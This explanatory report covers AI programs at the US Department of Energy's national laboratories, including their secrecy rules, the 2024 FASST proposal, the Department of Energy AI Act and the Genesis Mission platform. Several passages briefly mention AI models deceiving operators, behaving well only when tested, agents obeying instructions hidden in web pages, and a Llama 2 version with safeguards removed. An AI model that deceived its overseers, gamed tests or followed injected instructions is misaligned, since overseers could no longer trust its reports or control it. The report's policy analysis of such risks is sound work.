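# AI Programs at the US Department of Energy's National Laboratories and Their Safety Research

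## The laboratories, who runs them and what their secrecy categories mean

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, several of which grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Three design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. The rest work on physics, materials, energy, biology and computing. The laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, which DOE now wants to use for artificial intelligence (AI). DOE proposed an AI program called FASST in 2024, and since November 2025 it has led the Genesis Mission, a national effort to apply AI to science. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable general AI models, have signed agreements with several laboratories.

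A smaller part of this work concerns safety. Laboratory staff test whether a chatbot could help somebody build a weapon, look for ways to attack AI systems, and check AI tools before their colleagues rely on them. Anyone with good engineers and enough computing power could do some of this. Other parts require a security clearance, secret data or a guarded building, and few other organizations could do them. Knowing who runs the laboratories and what they keep secret helps distinguish the two kinds of work.

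### Government property, contractor staff

Management contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories for DOE and employ their staff, so the scientists there are not government employees. A contractor may be a university, a nonprofit or a company, and often several of these work in partnership. The arrangement dates from the 1940s, when the government wanted control over the production of fissionable material but did not want to lose the academic scientists and industrial firms that had made the atomic bomb possible, according to the Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview*. A more practical reason is that many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Gallo, 2026).

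The 16 laboratories all have the legal status of "federally funded research and development centers". The government gives such a center more access to data, staff and facilities than an ordinary contractor would get, including access to sensitive and proprietary data. In return, as Gallo explains, the center must act objectively and in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest, and not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. It may work for other agencies when no private firm has the capability. A laboratory therefore has a much stronger claim to AI testing that depends on weapons secrets than to testing that a private firm could do equally well.

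Contracts run for up to five years, and DOE can renew them. The nonprofit Battelle has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. DOE can also replace the contractor without closing the laboratory. It did so at Los Alamos in 2018 after health and safety problems, although the University of California was part of both the outgoing and the incoming management. Contractors' fees average less than 3.5% of a laboratory's annual operating costs, and less than 1% at the ten science laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* page. DOE grades the contractors of those ten laboratories every year, and the grades help set their fees.

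### Weapons laboratories and the others

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of DOE, oversees the three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive inside each weapon. Sandia is responsible for specialized nonnuclear components and for systems engineering across the whole arsenal, according to the Department of Energy's *Sandia National Laboratories* page. When the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, the three laboratories turned to computer simulation and smaller experiments to judge whether the weapons still worked. That is why they own such large computers and are so interested in AI that speeds up simulation.

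DOE's Office of Science oversees ten laboratories, and four other offices oversee one each. Contractors run all of the laboratories except one of those four, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which describes itself as the only laboratory in the system that the government both owns and operates (NETL, 2026). The table gives the contractors and spending figures that Gallo reports for fiscal year 2024.

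| Laboratory | Overseeing office | Contractor | Federally funded R&D, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | NNSA | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | 4,584.0 |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | Triad National Security | 3,918.3 |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security | 2,188.8 |
| Oak Ridge | Science | UT-Battelle | 2,091.2 |
| Pacific Northwest | Science | Battelle Memorial Institute | 1,585.7 |
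| Lawrence Berkeley | Science | University of California | 1,140.3 |
| Argonne | Science | UChicago Argonne | 1,075.8 |
| Brookhaven | Science | Brookhaven Science Associates | 747.5 |
| SLAC | Science | Stanford University | 527.4 |
| Fermilab | Science | Fermi Forward Discovery Group | 423.7 |
| Thomas Jefferson | Science | Jefferson Science Associates | 181.7 |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | Science | Princeton University | 135.7 |
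| Ames | Science | Iowa State University | 38.7 |
| Idaho | Nuclear Energy | Battelle Energy Alliance | 1,594.1 |
| Rockies (formerly Renewable Energy) | Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation | Alliance for Energy Innovation | 847.8 |
| Savannah River | Environmental Management | Battelle Savannah River Alliance | 250.4 |
| National Energy Technology | Hydrocarbons and Geothermal Energy | None: DOE runs it | Not in the survey |

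The 16 contractor-run laboratories add up to about $21.3 billion, and the three weapons laboratories account for half of that.

The overseeing office doesn't reliably show which laboratories do secret work, though. Oak Ridge began during the war as the site of a pilot plutonium reactor, and it still does classified nuclear work. Pacific Northwest has long supported efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Savannah River belongs to DOE's cleanup office, but the Department of Energy (2026) reported that NNSA has asked it to work out what to do with old nuclear materials with no agreed disposal route. All three have cleared staff and secure rooms. Fermilab and SLAC, by contrast, do essentially open research.

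### Restricted Data, clearances and controlled information

Most US government secrets are classified under a presidential order by an authorized official, who judges that releasing the information would damage national security and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The marking normally expires within 25 years. Restricted Data is a separate category, which Congress defined in the Atomic Energy Act as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except for what the government has since declassified. Information in this category is secret without any official's decision, so a new weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. It also has no automatic release date. The definition makes no exception for people outside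 government, which is why it matters to AI companies.

Restricted Data also carries the three ordinary levels, and DOE has its own clearances for it. A Q clearance requires a background investigation as deep as the one for a Top Secret clearance elsewhere in government, and it allows access to Restricted Data at every level. An L clearance requires a less extensive investigation and allows access to Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, plus ordinary classified information up to Secret. Holders of either clearance also need a reason to see the particular document. DOE puts the most sensitive weapons data in further categories, called Sigmas, that require separate approval. Sigma 20, for instance, covers crude and improvised nuclear devices, which is close to what a tester would worry about a chatbot explaining. People cannot apply for a clearance themselves, so an employer with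 government work that requires one has to sponsor them.

Laboratories hold much unclassified material that the law or government policy still restricts. Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information covers details such as the security measures at nuclear sites. Export control rules limit what staff may share with foreign nationals, even inside the building, about reactors, enrichment or some advanced computing. A broader label, Controlled Unclassified Information, includes personal records and companies' proprietary data. A paper or dataset with no classified content may therefore still have to stay inside the laboratory, so reviewers check for these categories too before anything goes out. An AI model trained on controlled documents may repeat them, so the laboratory may also have to restrict the model.

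### What a secure facility is

A secure area is a building or part of one enclosed by a fence or solid walls, with guards or badge readers at the entrance and lockers outside for phones and smart watches. Staff keep classified papers and drives in approved safes, or in an alarmed room built to serve as a large safe. Rooms for intelligence material, known as SCIFs, must meet additional standards, including soundproofing.

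A classified network is a separate set of computers, switches and cables with no connection to the internet. If it links two sites, approved devices encrypt the traffic before it leaves the building. Staff bring data in through controlled transfers and need a review before taking any out. The weapons laboratories often keep similar computers on their classified and unclassified networks. Livermore uses Tuolumne for unclassified research and the much larger El Capitan for classified work.

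Most people use commercial frontier models over the internet, on the developer's computers. That is impossible from a classified network, so either the developer hands over the model's weights (the numbers that training produced, and the company's most valuable property) for installation inside the network, or a cloud company builds an isolated, classified data center to host them. The developer can then see much less than usual of how people use the model, and updates arrive more slowly.

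### Three things "AI safety" can mean

DOE's recent documents call AI "Super Intelligence (SI)". President Trump told federal agencies to make this change in an executive order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that the order keeps the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law. SI therefore includes quite simple prediction software, and the term does not imply superhuman ability. DOE had adopted it by October 8, in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), although Giella found "AI" still in half of the 12 projects listed there.

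"Safety" is the more ambiguous term. The Department of Energy's page *What is Super Intelligence?* lists four kinds of work on "security and reliability": adversarial testing, testbeds, privacy technology and model assessment. These address at least three different questions.

One is about misuse, or whether a person could use the model to do serious harm. The adversarial testing on DOE's list mostly falls under this, since it concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The tester plays someone with bad intentions and sees how much the model's answers would help them. The list also mentions cyber threats to the power grid, but doesn't make clear whether DOE means people who attack the grid with AI or people who attack the AI that helps run it.

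The latter would fall under AI security, which means protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and manipulation. An attacker might plant corrupted examples in the training data, steal the weights, or question a model in ways that reveal the documents it learned from. This last attack matters more at a weapons laboratory than in most places. The privacy technologies on DOE's list partially defend against it by protecting the underlying data mathematically. A testbed lets developers try tools and hardware in an isolated setting.

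Assurance, the third meaning, is producing evidence that an AI system the laboratory itself uses does what it should and fails safely. Suppose a laboratory trains a fast AI program to stand in for a slow physics simulation. Even if nobody attacks or misuses the program, it can be dangerous if an engineer believes a wrong result in a region where it had few training examples. An older version of the page, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), warns that AI systems may produce "incorrect, unverifiable, and potentially harmful outputs". Model assessment, the remaining item on the list, is relevant to assurance to the extent that it measures how good models are at science.

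The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) includes procedures for deciding which of the department's AI uses are "high-impact" and for ending uses that break the rules. Under the White House guidance behind the plan, a use is high-impact, roughly, if officials rely mainly on the AI's output to make decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The guidance excludes AI that is part of a national security system, so it covers little of the AI used in weapons work.

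The three meanings overlap in practice. A trick that gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards is a security flaw and also a way someone might misuse the model. But a good result on one question is weak evidence about the others. A model that refuses every request about bombs may still be unreliable at simulating metals.

Many AI researchers outside government use "AI safety" mainly to mean the study of whether a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend or deceive the people testing it. Nothing on DOE's list is about this. Adversarial testing could in principle look for deception, and a testbed could host the experiments, but the department describes neither in those terms. An overview page is weak evidence about what individual scientists study and no evidence about classified projects. It does indicate what DOE regards as its role, and research on models' goals is at most marginal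 to that role. The omission also matters for assurance, because if a model behaved well only when it recognized a test, its results would not show how it behaves outside testing.

### What can confine work to a laboratory

Three conditions can make it hard or impossible to do a piece of safety work elsewhere:

- It needs cleared people. To judge whether a chatbot's answer about bomb design is correct, the person grading it has to know the correct answer, and that is usually Restricted Data. NNSA specialists began testing Anthropic's model Claude on this basis in 2024.
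- It needs weapons data. Someone checking an AI program that predicts how an aging warhead will behave has to compare its predictions with secret simulations and with records of past nuclear tests.
- It needs secure machines. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer meant for a classified network. Only people with access to such a network can examine how a model performs there.

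The three conditions often occur together, but they do not have to. A cleared specialist can question a public chatbot from an ordinary computer if the questions reveal nothing secret, but typing Restricted Data into a commercial service would be a disclosure. Much of what the laboratories call AI security work meets none of the conditions. Finding new ways to fool an image classifier, or to get past the safeguards of a model whose weights are public, takes skill and computing time, and university groups do it too.

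## The FASST proposal of 2024 and its plan for safe and trustworthy AI

In 2024, DOE proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), which would have put the 17 laboratories to work on large AI models for research, energy and national security. One of its four pillars was titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems", but most of that pillar was about building the models. The more specific safety commitments were in a Senate bill that never became law.

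### From workshops to a proposal

FASST grew out of planning by laboratory scientists. Well over a thousand researchers took part in seven workshops in 2019 and 2022. Carter, Feddema and colleagues (2023) summarized the second round in *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*. The six people who led the work came from Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge and the three weapons laboratories. They identified six broad uses of AI, including fast substitutes for physics simulations, robotic laboratories that run their own experiments, and "foundation models" (large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks).

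The FASST proposal's main argument was that DOE already had the computers, the data and the experience of running very large projects, while industry's goals only partly matched DOE's. It also argued that the safety research DOE needed for its own work would help everyone else. Scientists who use an AI model need to know whether its answers are accurate, how it reached them and whether it leaks data, and the public had begun to ask similar questions about chatbots. The proposal acknowledged one weakness in the plan, that AI specialists were leaving the laboratories and universities for industry.

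The name FASST had appeared by October 2023, on the last slide of *AI for Science, Energy and Security*, a presentation by Stevens, Carter and colleagues. They claimed that only DOE and NNSA could advance responsible AI while tying the research to science, energy and security missions. This is nearly true by definition, since those are DOE's missions, but it doesn't show that nobody else could do the safety research.

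Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST at a Washington conference in May 2024, describing the goal as something like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". The president had requested $455 million for it, according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. DOE published a roadmap on July 16. In its announcement, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), DOE promised new supercomputers and "trustworthy foundation AI models" but gave no schedule or budget. On September 12 it asked the public to comment on 16 questions, only one of which was about safety testing.

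### The four pillars

DOE named the pillars but set few public targets for them. The most detailed numbers are in slides from May 2024 by Rick Stevens, an associate laboratory director at Argonne and one of the plan's main promoters. Stevens, in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, described roughly this:

- **Data.** Staff would clean and organize DOE's scientific data, classified and unclassified, so that AI models could learn from it. The target was 1,000 trillion tokens (the small pieces into which developers cut text and other data) over five years. Stevens put the training data of Meta's Llama 3, a leading open model of the time, at 15 trillion.
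- **Computing.** DOE would buy new machines for training and running AI models, separate from those it uses for general simulation.
- **Models.** The laboratories would train about a dozen foundation models a year, each for a field such as materials, biology or nuclear security. Some would be for open science and others for national security work.
- **Applications.** Scientists would adapt the models to hundreds or thousands of DOE's own tasks, from planning the power grid to designing replacement parts for old weapons.

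Stevens estimated that all this would take the equivalent of 2,000 full-time staff, and he sketched what each year would deliver. An exaflop, the unit of computing power in the table, is a billion billion calculations per second.

| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Foundation models trained or updated | Applications | AI computing, exaflops | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
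| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The table has no column for safety because Stevens listed no yearly deliverables for it. His slides on risk came after the main talk, under the heading "Risk Discussion Backup".

### What the third pillar promised

DOE has since replaced the web page that described the pillars, but biosecurity researchers at Johns Hopkins University quoted it in their reply to the request for comment. According to Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024), in *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science*, the third pillar's first aim was to build, train, test and validate very large models for science. The safety benefit would come from the insight this work gave into how AI systems behave at scale, which would help DOE "predict and manage emergent behaviors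 for safety, security, trustworthiness, and privacy". Emergent behaviors are abilities or tendencies that a large model develops without being trained for them.

This has some merit, because people who train a large model can see the data, the intermediate versions and the failed runs, which outsiders usually can't. But learning about safety while building a model is different from having a plan to make it safe. DOE didn't define "trustworthy", name the behaviors it wanted to predict, or describe a test result that would keep a model from being used. It also didn't say whether a model's testers would be independent of its builders.

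The other safety activities that people associated with FASST began outside the proposal. NNSA was already red teaming AI models, meaning its experts tried to make them produce harmful results. Axios reported that it did this under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and DOE's request for comment called the tests "ongoing". DOE also had testbeds, which the request mentioned under computing.

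The backup slides are again the best guide to the plan's research on trustworthy models. Stevens wanted models that follow human values and operating limits, obey the known laws of physics, give reproducible results, cope with noisy data, resist attempts to extract restricted information and explain their reasoning. Most of these are assurance goals, but protecting restricted information is an AI security goal. He also listed open questions, such as how to compare the behavior of two models systematically and how to assess unexpected abilities. An evaluation program needs answers to these questions before it can certify anything, so the laboratories would have been near the start of this work in 2024.

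DOE did not publicly assign the pillar to particular laboratories. Stevens's hubs had no named locations, and the Senate bill would have made laboratories compete for them. AuroraGPT, a science model under development at Argonne, was the closest thing to a working example. One of its eight working groups handled evaluation, including trustworthiness and safety, and another handled the later training meant to align the model.

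The pillar also depended heavily on the other three. If DOE was to learn about safety by building large models, it first needed the data and the computers, and Stevens warned that slow data preparation would delay the whole effort. Checking a weapons model would also require classified data and machines. The applications would have been the real test, since a model that does well on a benchmark can still mislead an engineer. A budget cut anywhere in the program would therefore have delayed the safety work.

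### The Department of Energy AI Act

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to establish FASST in law on July 10, 2024, six days before the roadmap. The bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024), would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. For comparison, the Exascale Computing Project, in which DOE prepared software and hardware for its current generation of supercomputers, cost $1.8 billion over seven years, according to Stevens and colleagues.

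The bill reserved no money for safety. It would have required at least 10% of the funding, $240 million a year, to go to education and training. At least eight research centers would have received a minimum of $30 million a year each, for another $240 million. The Secretary of Energy could have spent much of the remaining 80% or so on safety, or almost none of it.

On substance the bill went further than the pillar. Within three years DOE was to start research across the department on "AI risks, reliability, safety, trustworthiness, and alignment", with both classified and unclassified data platforms for it. The bill defined alignment as research that tries to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions. A separate AI risk program would have evaluated and reduced dangers, in consultation with the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce and the intelligence agencies.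 DOE would have had to classify the risks, covering at least seven abilities of AI systems:

- producing information at a given classification level
- helping someone produce nuclear weapons information
- helping to create chemical, biological, radiological and similar threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy
- helping to write malware or mount other serious cyberattacks
- undermining public trust
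- deceiving a human operator or acting against the operator's goals
- acting autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions

The last two are what many researchers outside government mean by AI safety, and they would have given DOE a legal duty to study whether models deceive people. But the bill set no deadline for the classification, didn't require DOE to test any particular model, and gave DOE no power to block one.

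The Senate energy committee rewrote the bill before approving it on November 19. The amended *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024), reported two days later, kept the risk program and added two items to it, on theft or corruption of data by hackers and on unforeseen risks. It also kept the eight centers and a requirement to hire 500 researchers. But the committee removed the $2.4 billion, along with the minimum funding for each center and the share for education, so the bill no longer authorized a specific sum for the program. The committee also added a long section on screening visitors from rival countries.

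### What commenters asked for

Comments were first due on November 11, 2024, but DOE extended the deadline to February 17, 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest" in its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024). Respondents replied by email, and several organizations posted their replies online. The posted replies are not a representative sample, but they show where respondents disagreed.

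In *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, asked DOE to test for misuse and for "technical risks", which arise without anybody acting maliciously. It suggested that DOE adapt its tests with help from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body now named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). DOE would then use the results to decide how much of a model to release and how carefully to check users' identities.

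Hanke and colleagues proposed the most complete procedure, designed around models that could help cause a pandemic:

1. Define the dangerous abilities, starting from the harm to prevent and working backward.
2. Set measurable thresholds before testing, and decide in advance what happens if a model crosses one.
3. Run repeatable tests before release. These could be red teaming, automated question sets, or trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't.
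4. Apply safeguards according to how far the model exceeds the threshold, from screening users to stopping development.

The second step matters most, because a tester who sets the threshold after seeing the result will be under pressure to set it where the model passes. The authors asked DOE to involve weapons and biosecurity experts in this, because laypeople can't judge the answers and much of the relevant information is classified. They also wanted the details of tests kept secret, since a list of working questions and answers could guide an attacker. They thought even the bare finding that a model can do something dangerous might attract people who would misuse it. If DOE followed this advice, the public would see little of the evidence from the tests.

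Other groups put openness first. Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, asked DOE to make its work public by default and to let the open-source community help with red teaming, reasoning that more reviewers would find more flaws. Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that works on technology policy, supported publishing model weights in its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024), with red teaming and phased release to address security. It argued that outsiders can check a model only if they have access to it.

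These positions are fairly close for most of DOE's science. Hanke and colleagues also wanted most biological data to stay open, and would have restricted only narrow categories, such as data on how a potential pandemic virus evades immunity. Researchers with a legitimate need could still apply for access. The positions conflict mainly over model weights. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a phased release is cautious only until its last phase. Hanke and colleagues cite a version of Meta's Llama 2 with its safeguards removed, which was much more likely than the original to give information on biological weapons. Community red teaming is also limited, because volunteers without clearances can't grade answers about bomb design.

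### Arguments for and against putting the work in DOE

The best argument for DOE's role is that it has weapons data, cleared experts and classified computers. Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that FASST would focus on problems that the private sector "won't be investing in or can't invest in". The case for DOE is strong for nuclear questions but weaker for general research on how large models behave, which companies and universities also do.

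Another argument is that governments regulating AI need experts who don't work for the companies they regulate. Stevens thought DOE could be "a trusted neutral party", and Public Knowledge liked the idea of public models for similar reasons. But under FASST DOE would also have built models, bought large amounts of equipment from the industry and promoted AI to its own scientists, which would have given it some interest in finding that the technology works. Stevens himself complained that the government had focused on reducing AI's risks rather than exploiting the US advantage. DOE could have addressed this conflict of interest by separating testers from builders, but the proposal did not mention doing so.

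Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, praised the rest of the plan but warned Axios that keeping all the government's classified security models in DOE could create "a single point of attack". A spy who got into a model trained on many secret documents might extract material that would otherwise be spread over many safes and networks. The laboratories have long experience of guarding secrets, but little of guarding them inside AI models.

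Another concern was whether DOE had the capacity to carry out FASST. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group of nearly 400 companies, supported the proposal but listed obstacles that amount to a case against it. SIIA (2024) cited incompatible data rules across DOE's sites, little use of commercial cloud computing, and an official's remark that the program's models could "completely consume" DOE's supercomputers. Some of SIIA's members sell the software and services it recommended, so that advice deserves some skepticism. The data problems are better supported, since SIIA took them from the laboratories' 2023 report. Kaushik thought the program would need tens of billions of dollars over five years, well above the Senate's original $12 billion, to be comparable to private investment.

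The case for testing that depends on classified information is strong, but the case for the rest of the pillar is much weaker. A smaller program could have paid for testers with security clearances and classified computers without training a dozen foundation models a year. DOE may well need people who know how to build the most advanced models in order to judge them, as FASST's supporters would argue, but building a few would probably be enough to keep that expertise.

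### Why Congress never funded it as written

FASST needed new money from the start, as Dabbs (2024) noted in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* the day after the roadmap came out. Even the original bill would not have provided it. The bill would only have authorized spending up to a set amount, and Congress provides the money itself through separate appropriations laws. The president had requested $455 million, less than a fifth of what the bill would have authorized for one year.

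The bill expired when the Congress ended without passing it. A House committee had approved a companion bill by voice vote, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of HR 9671, HR 9710, HR 9720*. The last Senate action recorded on the American Institute of Physics' FYI page *Department of Energy AI Act* is the committee's approval on November 19, about six weeks before the Congress ended. The *Department of Energy AI Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct.

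The change of administration probably mattered as much. DOE still described FASST as "proposed" in December 2024, a month before President Trump took office, so the new officials inherited a plan that no law had authorized. The second comment period closed four weeks into their term. In November 2025 the administration launched its own program, the Genesis Mission. Neither the committee nor the new administration gave a public explanation that shows which obstacle was decisive. Objections to the safety pillar were probably not the reason, since the committee kept and slightly expanded the safety provisions when it removed the money.

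### The third pillar and DOE's page today

The web address that DOE used for FASST now leads to a page titled *What is Super Intelligence?*, which lists four kinds of DOE work on security and reliability. The page's "last updated" line is blank, but DOE must have revised it after September 29, 2026, when the president ordered agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence", and the present text was online by November 20. The comparison below uses the description of the pillar that Hanke and colleagues quoted, and notes where the Senate bill or the request for comment added something.

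| Subject | FASST's third pillar, 2024 | DOE's page, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building models | Build, train, test and validate very large models for science | An "integrated SI platform" for science, described separately from safety |
| Unexpected behavior | Predict and manage it | Nothing specific; DOE is "helping advance the science of SI risk" |
| Adversarial testing | Not in the description; "ongoing" in the request for comment | Against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyber threats to the power grid |
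| Testbeds | Not in the description; under computing in the Senate bill | Safe and secure ways for developers to test tools, hardware and algorithms |
| Privacy | One of the aims | Technologies that protect the underlying data mathematically |
| Measuring models | Test and validate, with no method given | Assess scientific capabilities and "model thresholds and performance" |
| Trustworthiness | In the pillar's title | The word does not appear |
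| Alignment and deception | Only in the Senate bill | Nothing |

DOE's current page describes adversarial testing and testbeds more concretely than the FASST pillar did, but this doesn't mean that DOE carried out the FASST plan. The page's phrase about model thresholds and performance already appeared in a September 2024 presentation (Department of Energy, 2024), on a slide about how DOE was implementing the 2023 executive order. A later slide presents FASST as a separate proposal. The testing therefore began under other authority and didn't need FASST funding, which probably explains why it outlasted the proposal. The research on predicting how large models behave did depend on FASST, and DOE's page describes no successor to it.

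## The Genesis Mission and what it asks of security and assurance

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. FASST had depended on a bill that never passed. The president could start Genesis without one, although much of the program still depends on money from Congress. The order requires the Secretary of Energy to connect the laboratories' computers, data and instruments in one AI platform for science. DOE's stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The order includes a good deal about security but does not contain the word "safety".

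### What the order requires

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Section 1 compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and describes a race for dominance in AI. Section 2 makes DOE responsible for the work, under the general leadership of the president's science adviser.

Section 3 of the order covers the American Science and Security Platform, for which DOE must provide computing, AI models and agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own), simulation tools, access to data, and equipment for automated experiments. DOE must follow federal rules on classification, cybersecurity and supply chains. The supply-chain rules concern tampering with chips or software before delivery. DOE must also track the provenance of the first datasets and models, meaning where each came from. This is the closest the order comes to assurance, because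 staff who get a strange result from a model need to know what data it was trained on.

Section 4 requires a list of at least 20 national challenges, which DOE reviews every year. Section 5 covers outside collaborators and contains the order's most detailed security rules. DOE must write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and hold collaborators to "uniform and stringent" rules on data access and cybersecurity. Those rules must cover classification, privacy and export controls. DOE must also vet users to the "highest standards", which the order doesn't define. The order sets no deadline for the rules on outside collaborators.

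Section 6 requires DOE to report to the president every year on the platform's status, its users, research results, partnerships and any further authority needed. The required topics do not include security incidents, failed tests or wrong results. Section 7 makes the order subject to available funding and gives nobody the right to sue over it.

Almost all of these requirements protect the platform and its data from unauthorized access. No clause requires DOE to test whether a model is accurate, whether it could help someone build a weapon, or whether an agent stays within its instructions.

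### Which deadlines DOE met

Most of the order's deadlines were for internal government work that did not have to be published, so the public evidence is patchy. The best sources are Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) and the Department of Energy's late-March slides, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026).

| Due in 2026 | Task | Public evidence |
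|---|---|---|
| January 23 | Send the White House at least 20 challenges | DOE had published 26 by February 13, but did not say when it submitted them |
| February 22 | Identify available computing resources | The March slides list partner facilities and new supercomputers |
| 30 days after DOE's list | White House review, and work with other agencies on a longer list | The March slides still have 26 challenges; the 33 came later |
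| March 24 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add outside data securely | DOE was still writing a cybersecurity and user vetting plan for the platform in late March |
| July 22 | Review robotic laboratories and the standards they need | The order did not require publication |
| August 21 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | DOE showed a video on July 22 |
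| November 24 | First annual report to the president | DOE published a fact sheet that day; the report itself need not be public |

The order set a March 24 deadline for a plan to add datasets, and the plan that was unfinished in March may be a different one. Still, the unfinished plan shows that DOE was choosing partners and inviting applications before it had decided how to vet users.

The August deadline mattered most because it was for showing the platform at work. DOE presented the platform a month early, at a summit in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a pre-recorded video that started after several delays and disappointed some of the audience. The director of Savannah River National Laboratory still spoke of using the platform "as it emerges". In June, NNSA (2026) had called Aires Tide, a test vehicle for flight experiments that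 it developed with AI and 3D printing, the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". The vehicle is better evidence than the video, but it came from one NNSA-led project and doesn't show whether hundreds of outside teams could use the same system.

DOE probably met this deadline as written, since the order only required it to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability. Neither event gave the public a measure of how often the platform fails.

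### How the platform works

Two programs funded by DOE's Office of Science build much of the Genesis Mission, alongside NNSA-funded teams. The American Science Cloud connects computers, data and instruments that stay at their own laboratories. The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, writes reusable software for preparing data and building models and agents.

A researcher signs in through their own institution, which vouches for them, then picks an AI model and generates a key to use it. The promise in the video was "No waiting on procurement." The American Science Cloud has a catalog of datasets and moves the ones the researcher chooses to the laboratory supercomputer or commercial cloud where the computing will happen. The researcher can then train a model, adapt an existing one or run simulations there.

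Agents then join these pieces together by calling simulation programs and databases through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Users can also add tools they have written. Los Alamos has adapted its agent system URSA for the platform. According to the Department of Energy, URSA's agents plan research, write and run code, search the web and propose new hypotheses.

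The last step is to run experiments in the laboratory. Pacific Northwest's SciLink software, for example, plans chemical separations and uses the results to choose better conditions for the next attempt. Its separations have recovered high-purity magnesium from water that comes up with oil and gas, and samarium from old magnets. The measurements then become data for the next round.

Errors and attacks could enter at each of these points. The planned checks below come from the order, the March slides and DOE's descriptions of individual challenges.

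| Step | What could go wrong | Planned check |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in | A thief uses a login stolen from one partner institution | User vetting, authentication and access control |
| Data | Someone plants false records, or restricted material gets into a training set | Provenance tracking, curation, and classification and export control rules |
| Computing | An intruder copies data or model weights | Federal cybersecurity and supply chain standards; secure enclaves, which isolate sensitive work |
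| Models | A model is wrong about cases unlike its training data | ModCon teams named "Model Evaluation" and "Safety and Security" |
| Agents | An agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page, or builds on an early mistake | "Telemetry & control", meaning that staff can monitor agents and intervene |
| Instruments | A bad command damages equipment, or a faulty sensor misleads the next round | Operating standards for robotic laboratories; human supervision in some projects |

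The checks at the top of this table are much better defined than those at the bottom. Federal agencies have decades of rules for logins, networks and restricted documents. For models and agents, the slides list little more than the names of teams and functions. They don't describe the tests, the score a model needs, or specify whether the evaluation team can keep a model off the platform. The Department of Energy's web page *The Genesis Mission Platform* promises "trustworthy scientific output" without naming any check.

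Experiments make up for some of this. If SciLink predicts a pure metal and the chemist gets something else, the error will be obvious within days. An engineer who relies on an AI prediction about a reactor part that has to last for decades won't find out so quickly. The reactor project Prometheus is meant to address this by having its agents run simulations based on nuclear codes that engineers have already validated. That helps as long as the agent sets up the right simulation and reads the output correctly.

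The platform's controls also don't cover models that leave it. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) started an initiative to produce open-weight scientific models, which anyone will be able to download. Testing for misuse therefore has to come before release, as Hanke and colleagues argued about FASST's models.

### The projects, the challenges and the consortium

By its first anniversary the Genesis Mission had 33 challenges, 20 participating agencies, and 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). DOE had announced a competition in March and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Small "Phase I" teams get nine months to show that AI improves a piece of research. Larger "Phase II" teams get up to three years.

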